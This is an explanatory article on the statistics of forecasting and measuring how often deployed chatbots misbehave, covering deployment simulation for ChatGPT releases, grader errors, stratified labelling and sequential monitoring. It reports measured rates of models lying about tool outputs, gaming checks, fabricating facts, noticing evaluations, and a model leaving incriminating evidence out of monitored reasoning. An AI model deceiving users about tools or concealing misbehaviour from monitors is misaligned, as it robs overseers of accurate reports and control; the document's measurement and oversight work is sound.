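Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. They tested it on ChatGPT releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the old rates would continue.

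### How deployment simulation works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply in a setting that imitates the real product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list of categories. They then finalize a grader prompt for each category. The forecast for a category is the share of simulated replies that its grader labels "yes". After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

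Let $h$ be a conversation opening, let $F_0$ and $F_1$ now be the distributions of openings in the two periods, and let $m_1(h)$ be the chance that the new model's reply to $h$ is harmful. If the setting is realistic and the grader accurate, the forecast averages $\int m_1\,dF_0$, and its bias is

$$\int m_1\,dF_0-\theta_1=\int m_1\,d(F_0-F_1).$$

Reweighting applies the old harm rates to the new mix of questions. Simulation misses any change in what users ask, because it combines the new harm rates with the old mix.

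In the worked example, suppose the monitor scores only the user's question and a new version of the chatbot doubled the harm rate in the medium bin. A simulation that replays the earlier questions would give 90% of 0.02%, plus 9% of 2%, plus 1% of 20%, or 0.398%. The true later rate is 0.956%, because new users also brought riskier questions. If the medium bin had become more dangerous only because more of its questions concerned drug combinations, the simulation would give the old rate, 0.308%. But if the questions had stayed the same and the new version made its usual mistakes three times as often, the simulation would be right on average, while reweighting gave only 0.392%.

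Simulating more replies would not fix the bias. The forecast of 0.398%, based on 200,000 simulated replies, already has a standard error of 0.014 percentage points.

The openings also contain the old model's earlier replies. A user who got a vague answer from the old model may have asked a follow-up question that a clearer answer from the new model would have made unnecessary. Simulating whole conversations might reduce this problem, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

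### The test on GPT-5 releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It made 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories at each of three model changes. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

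Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each category keeps the rate it had under the old model. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models answered badly, which covers nine of the content categories. To convert a model's score on these prompts into a production rate, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both quantities, using only three earlier models, which is very few for a fit. For GPT-5.4, this method forecast 0.7 cases of help with non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 11.4.

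The nine categories and three releases give 27 changes whose direction both methods could predict. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, although a forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study.

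In five of the 13 cases, only the simulation was right. Three of these concern extremism, where Challenging Prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the four models and so could not predict a change. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts nine. The simulation therefore did better only on large changes, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance which changes will be large. Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

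Both rates in each of these comparisons come from simulation, so an error that affects the old and new models equally cancels out. If a developer instead compares the forecast with the old model's real rate, that error remains. In the published figures, eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differ from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and three of those eight get the direction of the change wrong.

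### Forecasts of the rate itself

Across all 60 forecasts, the simulated and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Even a simple forecast can achieve a high correlation, because rates differ enormously between categories and common misbehaviour mostly stays common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold over all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error is about 1.5-fold for both the simulation and the reused rates.

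The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

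The simulation did very well at forecasting the rate of lying about tools, which tripled, an increase that anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. But it forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when in fact that rate also tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high, which matters because underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

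The planned statistical test scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. For a rare category with true rate $\theta$, a forecast of $p$ scores worse than a perfect forecast by about

$$\theta\log\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p$$

per turn. Multiplying both rates by 100 multiplies this penalty by 100, so a twofold error matters far more in a common category than in a rare one.

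The researchers averaged the difference in score between the simulation and the previous-rate baseline over the 20 categories. They then flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination to see how often chance alone would produce an average at least as favourable to the simulation. This happened in 66% of the combinations ($p = 0.66$), so there is no evidence that the simulation was better. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 categories but slightly worse on average.

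That average depends heavily on a few categories. Compared with the other method, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and best on lying about tools. Excluding just fabricated facts would have made the average favour the simulation. The test therefore doesn't show that the two methods are equally good either.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern partly follows from how the categories were split, because the old rate is necessarily off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. A developer could use this result only if they knew beforehand which rates would change that much.

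### When the researchers fixed the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the production results. The revised forecasts came too late for the developer to use in deciding whether to release the model.

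After seeing the results, the researchers found that an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates had made that baseline too weak. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | $p$ against the previous rate | $p$ against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
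| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections weakened the simulation's result, so they don't look like an attempt to improve it. But the researchers made them after seeing the outcomes, and they say that the final advantage over Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory, even though $p$ is below 0.05. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either baseline.

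### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users start different conversations or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. Write $r(5.4)$ for GPT-5.4's observed rate in some category, and $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its simulated rate on openings from GPT-5.2's traffic. Once GPT-5.4 has traffic of its own, the researchers can also replay that traffic to get $r(5.4\to5.4)$. The total error is then a product:

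$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)} .$$

The ratio $r(5.4)/r(5.4\to5.4)$ compares real and simulated replies to openings from the same traffic, so it measures the effect of differences between the real and simulated settings. The ratio $r(5.4\to5.4)/r(5.4\to5.2)$ keeps the model and the setting fixed, so it measures the effect of the change in openings. The two effects can partly cancel each other.

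The largest errors came mainly from the setting. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the setting must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a simulation pipeline that differed from the one serving real users. They say they have since fixed this, but they report no new forecasts of ChatGPT traffic from the repaired pipeline.

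This is fairly good news, because a developer can repair a pipeline but cannot stop users from changing. Still, the 2.5-fold figure comes from a single change of model, when the product changed little. In the worked example, new traffic alone makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2.4.

Before a release, a developer can check the evaluation setup by having the old model answer conversation openings from its own traffic and comparing the resulting harm rate with its real one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.4. Because the rates differed, OpenAI described the pipeline as experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

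Multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates turns this check into a correction. In the published figures for the nine content categories and three releases, the corrected forecast is closer to the observed rate than the uncorrected one only about half the time. The error in the setting seems to vary too much from model to model for such a simple correction, and in the rarest categories the ratio depends on a handful of cases.

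Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, but the simulated conversations looked like tests about as rarely as real ones did. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of items from conventional test sets. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A reply under the forum post suggests that tool errors explain the lower simulated figure. Unexpected errors can make a model suspect a test, and the ChatGPT simulation may have reproduced fewer of them.

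### Recent traffic or a longer window

The developer also has to decide how far back to collect openings. A long window covers more kinds of conversation and is less affected by a holiday or news event, but recent traffic should be closer to what the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose long windows. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the traffic they wanted to forecast began on 12 March, so even the newest openings were nearly six weeks old by then.

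They later thought that recent traffic might have been better, because misbehaviour rates varied so much during each model's deployment. But the evidence for this is indirect, and the largest changes came with new models. Recent openings cannot reflect later edits to the system prompt, which may account for some of the variation within deployments. Weekly samples are also smaller, so some of their variation must be due to chance. A direct test would make two forecasts for the same release, one from each kind of window, and compare their errors.

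If 200,000 conversations are spread evenly over seven and a half weeks, the final week has about 27,000, which would contain only one or two cases of a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns. A developer with ChatGPT's traffic can draw more conversations from that week, but a small developer may have to use the longer window.

### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI staff ran all of these tests, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Outsiders could not repeat the whole study, because checking a forecast requires the company's private traffic, but they can run the simulation on public conversations. OpenAI tested how well this works.

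Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to publication. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would have the lower rate in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

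*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. For a harm observed in 10 of every 100,000 turns, that means a forecast between about 1 and 110. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell common misbehaviour from rare, but it would hardly be precise enough to check whether a developer had met a numerical limit.

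The forecasts were least accurate where usage has changed most. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The sample includes little of the tool use and long tasks that have since become common. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with such work. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the two figures probably use different measures. Errors were plausibly larger in those six categories, though not by a factor of 37.

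OpenAI's graders read a model's private reasoning when judging misalignment, but outside auditors usually cannot see it. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger set of models, the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, to about three times its previous size. The WildChat conversations may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models because the users were talking to ChatGPT.

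### Grader errors

Comparing a forecast with grades from after the release tests the simulation but not the grader. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly even though both overstate the harm rate. The Rogan–Gladen method could correct for these errors, but it would need the grader's error rates on the new model's replies.

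Those error rates may also depend on how the developer prepares the data. The GPT-5.5 card reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts over GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false positives in this category, and that it may have affected the two models differently. The card also gives rates for the model without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy, and expects violations in the product to be rarer. A developer has to decide whether to forecast the rate for the model alone or for the product before comparing the forecast with other rates.

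Graders that read a model's reasoning can also miss misbehaviour if the model leaves the evidence out of that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, part of the fall in flags could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This effect may be small on ordinary tasks, because the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, but the number of flags alone is not enough to determine how much of the fall reflects better behaviour.

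### Models that use tools

Simulation is hardest when a model acts on the world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and earlier actions. It is often impossible to recreate these conditions exactly. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, and gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra information, and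 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. The original conversation helps the simulator less when the new model approaches the task differently, which is when its behaviour is most likely to differ. Rare misbehaviour may also follow from rare tool failures, which a simulator could get wrong without making most continuations look artificial. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 gave misalignment rates close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence of accuracy. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with its later behaviour.

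### Very rare harms and new uses

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a simulation with 200,000 replies, a harm at exactly that rate would appear once on average and not at all 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count so that no forecast is zero. A harm that never appears therefore gets a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, whether its true rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Measuring a rate of one in 200,000 with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 20 million simulated replies, because about 100 of them would need to be harmful.

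Some harms are rare because few users ask the question that triggers them. In that case, the developer can simulate more of the risky conversations and give each one less weight when estimating the rate, as with a calibration sample that contains extra high-scoring turns. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating.

Other harms are rare because the model almost always answers the triggering question safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* handles this case by sampling replies from deliberately unsafe versions of the model. If the real model gives reply $a$ to opening $h$ with probability $p(a\mid h)$ and the unsafe version does so with probability $q(a\mid h)$, then

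$$P(\text{harm}\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(a\mid h)}{q(a\mid h)}\,y(h,a)\right],$$

where $y(h,a)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful. This is importance weighting again, applied to replies instead of traffic, and it needs the same overlap. The unsafe version has to produce every kind of harmful reply that the real model might give.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method, tested on the small model Qwen 3 4B, that mixes the model with an altered version and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter objected that the altered version and the original might use different words to insult people. The mixture would then make only the altered version's word more common, and the extrapolated rate of insults could be far too low. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's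 internal activations, but only for outputs of a single token (a word or part of one). To turn any of these estimates into a deployment's harm rate, the developer still needs to know how often users will ask each question.

Developers cannot use old traffic to estimate the harm rate for uses that don't exist yet. If a chatbot's new version adds photo uploads, simulating more of the old conversations won't produce one with a photo. The developer could write or collect such conversations and measure the new model's harm rate on them, but would have to guess their share of future traffic. At a harm rate of 4%, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate if they made up 5% of turns, but only 0.04 if they made up 1%. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

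## Labelling a small sample from the deployment

Once the new version is running, the developer can label a random sample of its replies. This sample provides the guarantee that the earlier labels could not, even if the users or the chatbot have changed since those labels were collected.

Labelling is expensive. Suppose the developer in the worked example can pay for 2,000 new labels. A simple random sample would contain about 19 harmful turns, and the estimated harm rate would have a standard error of 0.218 percentage points. A typical 95% interval would run from 0.53% to 1.38%, which is too wide for many decisions. The old data can help the developer get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

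### From sampling probabilities to an estimate

The developer starts by giving every later turn $i$ a known chance $\pi_i$ of selection, which can be higher for turns with high monitor scores but must never be zero. They draw the sample, label it by the same procedure as before, and weight each label by $1/\pi_i$. They can then add predictions from the old fit and correct them with the weighted residuals of the new sample, using the difference estimator. The old data $D_0$ affect only the predictions and the selection probabilities, and the developer fixes both before drawing the sample. The resulting estimate $\hat\theta_1$ is therefore right on average, as it was within a single period:

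$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_1\mid D_0]=\theta_{1,N}.$$

If the old harm rates are badly out of date, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

Suppose there are ten million later turns, and the developer labels 562 from the low bin, 841 from the medium bin and 597 from the high bin. Each labelled turn then represents about 14,200 turns in the low bin, 2,020 in the medium bin and 500 in the high bin. A typical sample has no harmful turns in the low bin, 17 in the medium bin and 119 in the high bin. The weighted total is about 94,200 harmful turns, or 0.94% of traffic. Without the weights, the developer would report 136 in 2,000, or 6.8%.

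In this case the residual correction changes nothing, because every turn in a bin has the same prediction and the developer fixes the number of labels per bin. If the developer instead decided independently for each turn whether to label it, the number of labels per bin would vary by chance, and the correction would reduce the standard error from 0.110 to 0.107 points.

Predictions that vary within a bin could help more, but the gain is often small. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed the labelling of evaluation sets that people had already labelled in full, so they knew the right answer. After they divided each set into ten score bins, the best possible linear correction within bins reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%, because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores. In the worked example,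 separate predictions for painkillers and drug combinations would reduce the residual variance in the medium bin by less than 1%.

### Where to spend the labels

More labels should go to bins that are large or have variable labels. If bin $b$ has a share $w_b$ of the traffic and a harm rate $m_b$, its labels have standard deviation $\sigma_b=\sqrt{m_b(1-m_b)}$. The variance of the estimate is $\sum_b w_b^2\sigma_b^2/n_b$, and for a total of $n$ labels it is smallest when

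$$n_b=n\,\frac{w_b\sigma_b}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The developer knows the later shares from the monitor but can calculate $\sigma_b$ only from the old harm rates.

| Allocation of 2,000 labels | Low | Medium | High | Harmful turns found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,600 | 340 | 60 | 19 | 0.218 |
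| Bins in proportion to traffic | 1,600 | 340 | 60 | 19 | 0.204 |
| In proportion to raw score | 107 | 685 | 1,208 | 255 | 0.146 |
| Equal numbers | 667 | 667 | 666 | 147 | 0.112 |
| Neyman, old harm rates | 562 | 841 | 597 | 136 | 0.107 |
| Neyman, true later harm rates | 480 | 1,010 | 510 | 122 | 0.105 |

Allocating labels by the old harm rates is almost as good as the best possible allocation, even though the medium bin's rate has doubled. It gives the same precision as about 8,300 labels from a simple random sample. But the standard error calculated from the old rates is 0.090 points, while the sample's actual standard error is 0.107. As with the choice of sample size, the reported standard error should come from the new labels.

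Finding more harmful turns does not always make the estimate more precise. Sampling in proportion to the raw score finds 255, nearly twice as many as Neyman allocation, but leaves only 107 labels for the 80% of traffic in the low bin. When harm is rare, $\sigma_b$ is close to the square root of the bin's harm rate, so sampling in proportion to the square root of the score works better. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.108 points, even though the raw scores overstate harm in every bin.

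The advice from studies that compare allocations is quite different, mostly because the outcomes they measured were common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then estimated its accuracy, which was 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers of labels per group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Equal numbers did worst because they put too many labels in tiny groups. In the worked example, the high bin is also small, but it contains most of the harm, so equal numbers do well.

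Liu and colleagues recommend starting with label numbers proportional to bin size, because using scores to allocate labels is risky. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect of using scores on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one of the failures, the automatic scores indicated that the answers in the top bin were almost certainly correct, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be correct.

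For a harm rate, the equivalent danger is a new kind of failure that the monitor misses. If the low bin's harm rate rose from 0.02% to 0.5%, the sample allocated by old harm rates would have a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample. The sample allocated by raw scores would have a standard error of 0.55 points, because each harmful low-scoring turn in it would add about 0.75 points to the estimate.

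Old data can also suggest labelling none of the low bin. About one calibration sample in six contains no harmful low-scoring turns, so its estimated $\sigma_b$ for that bin is zero. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prevent this by setting a minimum probability of selection, $\pi_{\min}$:

$$\pi(s)=\min\{1,\ \max[\pi_{\min},\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)]\},$$

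where $\lambda$ is chosen to meet the labelling budget.

The developer could label a random pilot sample from the later period and use it, rather than old harm rates, to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. However, pooling all the labels in each bin can then bias the estimate. A bin where the pilot happens to find no harm looks uniform and gets few further labels, so its low estimate stands, while a bin where the pilot happens to find too much harm gets more labels, which pull its estimate back down. In tests by Liu and colleagues on the 19 systems, a cautious pilot method reduced the error for 17 of them, but its ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. Ameur and colleagues avoid the bias by assigning each unit in advance to either the pilot or the second wave, weighting it by that wave's probabilities, and keeping second-wave labels out of the pilot's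 predictions.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. The system, described by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimates the share of views that went to content violating a policy. An item seen a million times therefore counts a million times as much as one seen once. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views and a risk score $s_j$, its chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

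$$C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon).$$

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk scores affect the sampling, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps low-scoring items eligible. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content isn't left out. The estimate weights the sampled items by the inverse of their draw probabilities $p_j$:

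$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jy_j/p_j}{\sum_j C_j/p_j}.$$

One sample also gives separate estimates for each country, type of page or age of content, because Pinterest records how each sampled item's views divide among these categories. If the risk model gets worse, the intervals should widen, but the estimate should stay unbiased. When engineers replace the risk model, they run the old and new versions together and check that the two estimates agree within sampling error.

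In three policy areas, using risk scores as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. As the worked example shows, that doesn't translate directly into precision. The more useful figure is the smallest change that Pinterest can detect between one week and the next with 80% power, which is 5 to 6.5% of the usual rate, using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of one day's estimate, this change is

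$$(1.96+0.84)\,\sqrt{2/7}\;\sigma .$$

With 2,000 labels a day allocated using the old harm rates, the chatbot's developer could detect a change of about 0.16 percentage points, or 17% of the later rate. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes errors on different days are independent.

Pinterest can label so many items because a language model does the labelling. People check a random subsample, and experts maintain a set of reference labels. Random sampling guarantees an unbiased estimate of the share that the model would label as violating, which may differ from the share that violates the policy. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but prefer to monitor the labeller's error rates and keep the main metric simple. Leaving out the correction matters when violations are rare, because even a small rise in the false-positive rate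 would inflate the estimate, however many items the model labelled. Dobi and colleagues also report that in many policy areas, day-to-day variation comes more from labelling decisions and changes in topics than from sampling error.

The paper does not publish the actual violation rates, so outsiders cannot check the estimates against another source. Its comparison of interval widths comes from a simulation with invented data.

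### Random audits of agents

A grader's error rates are especially likely to change when it grades agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three graders of web agents recognised 84 to 88% of successful attempts among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18 to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and it does not show that length itself caused the fall. If the analysis is right, a new version of an agent that makes longer attempts could appear to fail more often just because the grader recognises fewer of its successes.

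In a simulation of four agents whose attempts differed in this way, the Rogan–Gladen correction used the same average error rates for every agent. Its estimates were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, even though those averages were exactly right for the calibration data. Its 95% intervals covered the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. With human labels for a random sample of each agent's attempts, the maximum bias was below 0.3 points and coverage was 94 to 95%.

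Optimal allocation helped much less here than in the worked example, where a harm monitor separates turns whose labels almost never vary from turns whose labels vary a lot. Agents' successes and failures are common everywhere, so there is less to gain from sampling some attempts more heavily than others. In one simulation, choosing attempts with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above the best possible. A pilot and a second wave removed most of that excess with 500,000 attempts but almost none of it with 20,000. The study's main results come from simulations, and the method still needs testing on real agents and graders.

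### Testing whether the old fit still holds

With later labels, the developer can finally test whether the old harm rates still apply. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose such a test for scores from language-model judges. They fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into expected ratings from a more trusted source. For each new model or time period, they collect a few trusted ratings and test whether the mean residual is zero:

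$$\mathbb{E}_1[y-m_0(s)]=0 .$$

The evaluator keeps using the old curve if it passes the test, and otherwise refits it or declines to report an absolute value. The test checks the right quantity, the old fit's bias, because the mean later residual is that bias with its sign reversed.

Landesberg and Narayan tried it on 4,961 prompts with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 as the trusted source, so the study contains no human ratings. They fitted the curve to answers from one model configuration and tested it on four others. Three passed, and the fourth, which was instructed to give unhelpful answers, failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift that large is easy to detect, but the old fit in the worked example is wrong by 0.170 percentage points, about 180 times smaller on the same scale.

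The difference between the new estimate and the old fit has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.107^2+0.133^2}\approx 0.171\text{ points}.$$

The true gap is therefore only one standard error, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects it about 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the developer would wrongly keep the old fit. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 trusted ratings for each test. A random sample of 200 turns would contain about two harmful ones, and the test would detect the gap about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

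More new labels would not solve this, because much of the uncertainty comes from the old fit. Even if the developer labelled every later turn, they would detect the gap only 25% of the time. Treating the old fit as exact would make the test look more powerful, but with 2,000 new labels it would then reject about 27% of the time when no harm rate had changed. Those rejections would come from random error in the calibration sample, so they would be evidence that this particular fit is inaccurate, not that the chatbot had changed.

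Testing the bins separately is better. Comparing the old and new rates in the medium bin alone detects the doubling about 40% of the time, because it excludes noise from the high bin. If the developer tests all three bins and corrects for multiple comparisons, the detection rate falls to about 25%. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking residuals at different score levels, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall mean.

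Failing a test is useful evidence that something has changed, but passing is only weak evidence of no change. The developer doesn't need to pass a test before reporting a rate, because the difference estimator is unbiased whether or not the test passes. Landesberg and Narayan mention correcting the old fit by its mean residual, but recommend against relying on this by default because it fixes only the mean. That is a good reason for caution when comparing individual answers or subgroups, but not when estimating a harm rate, which is itself a mean.

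### Combining the old and new estimates

The old fit still contains information, so discarding it completely may be wasteful. Suppose the developer gives it weight $a$ and gives the new estimate weight $1-a$. If the old fit has bias $b$ and variance $V_0$, and the new estimate has variance $V_1$ and no bias, the combined mean squared error is

$$a^2(V_0+b^2)+(1-a)^2V_1 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

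$$a^*=\frac{V_1}{V_1+V_0+b^2}.$$

In the example this is $0.107^2/(0.107^2+0.133^2+0.170^2)$, or about 20%. The root-mean-square error falls modestly, from 0.107 to 0.096 points, and the developer could achieve this only by knowing the bias.

If they assume the bias is zero, the formula gives the old fit a weight of 39%. The error is then 0.107 points, the same as without the old data, but the combined estimate is biased and its 95% interval covers the true rate only about 87% of the time. In general, this weighting improves on the new labels alone only if

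$$|b|<\sqrt{V_0+V_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the gap between the two estimates, so a bias exactly at the limit would go undetected 83% of the time. Lumley's comparison of estimators within one population had a similar break-even point. The problem is worse with 100,000 old labels. The old fit then looks so precise that it gets 87% of the weight, and the error rises to 0.152 points.

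The developer could estimate the squared bias by squaring the observed gap and subtracting $V_0+V_1$, setting any negative result to zero. But the observed gap is so noisy that this estimate is zero in nearly half of samples. Using it in the formula reduces the error only to about 0.104 points. If the bias were twice as large and the standard errors were the same, the error would be 0.116 points, which is larger than the error from ignoring the old fit.

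Combining the old and new estimates makes most sense when the developer has independent reasons to think that little has changed, for example because the model and system prompt are the same and the users are similar. If the harm rates in all three bins had stayed the same, pooling would have reduced the error from 0.090 to 0.075 points. After a new release, it is safer to use the old labels only to decide how many new labels to collect in each bin.

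### Watching the rate as labels arrive

A developer who labels turns continuously will also want to check the results continuously. Ordinary confidence intervals and tests are not designed for repeated checks, and each additional check is another chance to be misled by random error. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval was recalculated after each of 3,000 attempts, and in only 53.5% of runs did every interval contain the true rate.

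One solution treats the data as a series of bets. To test a particular harm rate, the evaluator starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets on each new result being above or below what that rate predicts. If the rate is right, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject the rate whenever the money reaches 20, however often they look. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence. In the same simulation, it contained the true rate from start to finish in 99.5% of runs, but its intervals were wider.

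The guarantee in that study requires a stable target, such as one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks, so it does not cover a harm rate that changes during monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) handles that case by tracking the average rate since monitoring began. The method uses a tuned difference estimator to combine the few true labels and many predictions in each new batch. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running average exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a set limit, even if the predictions are poor.

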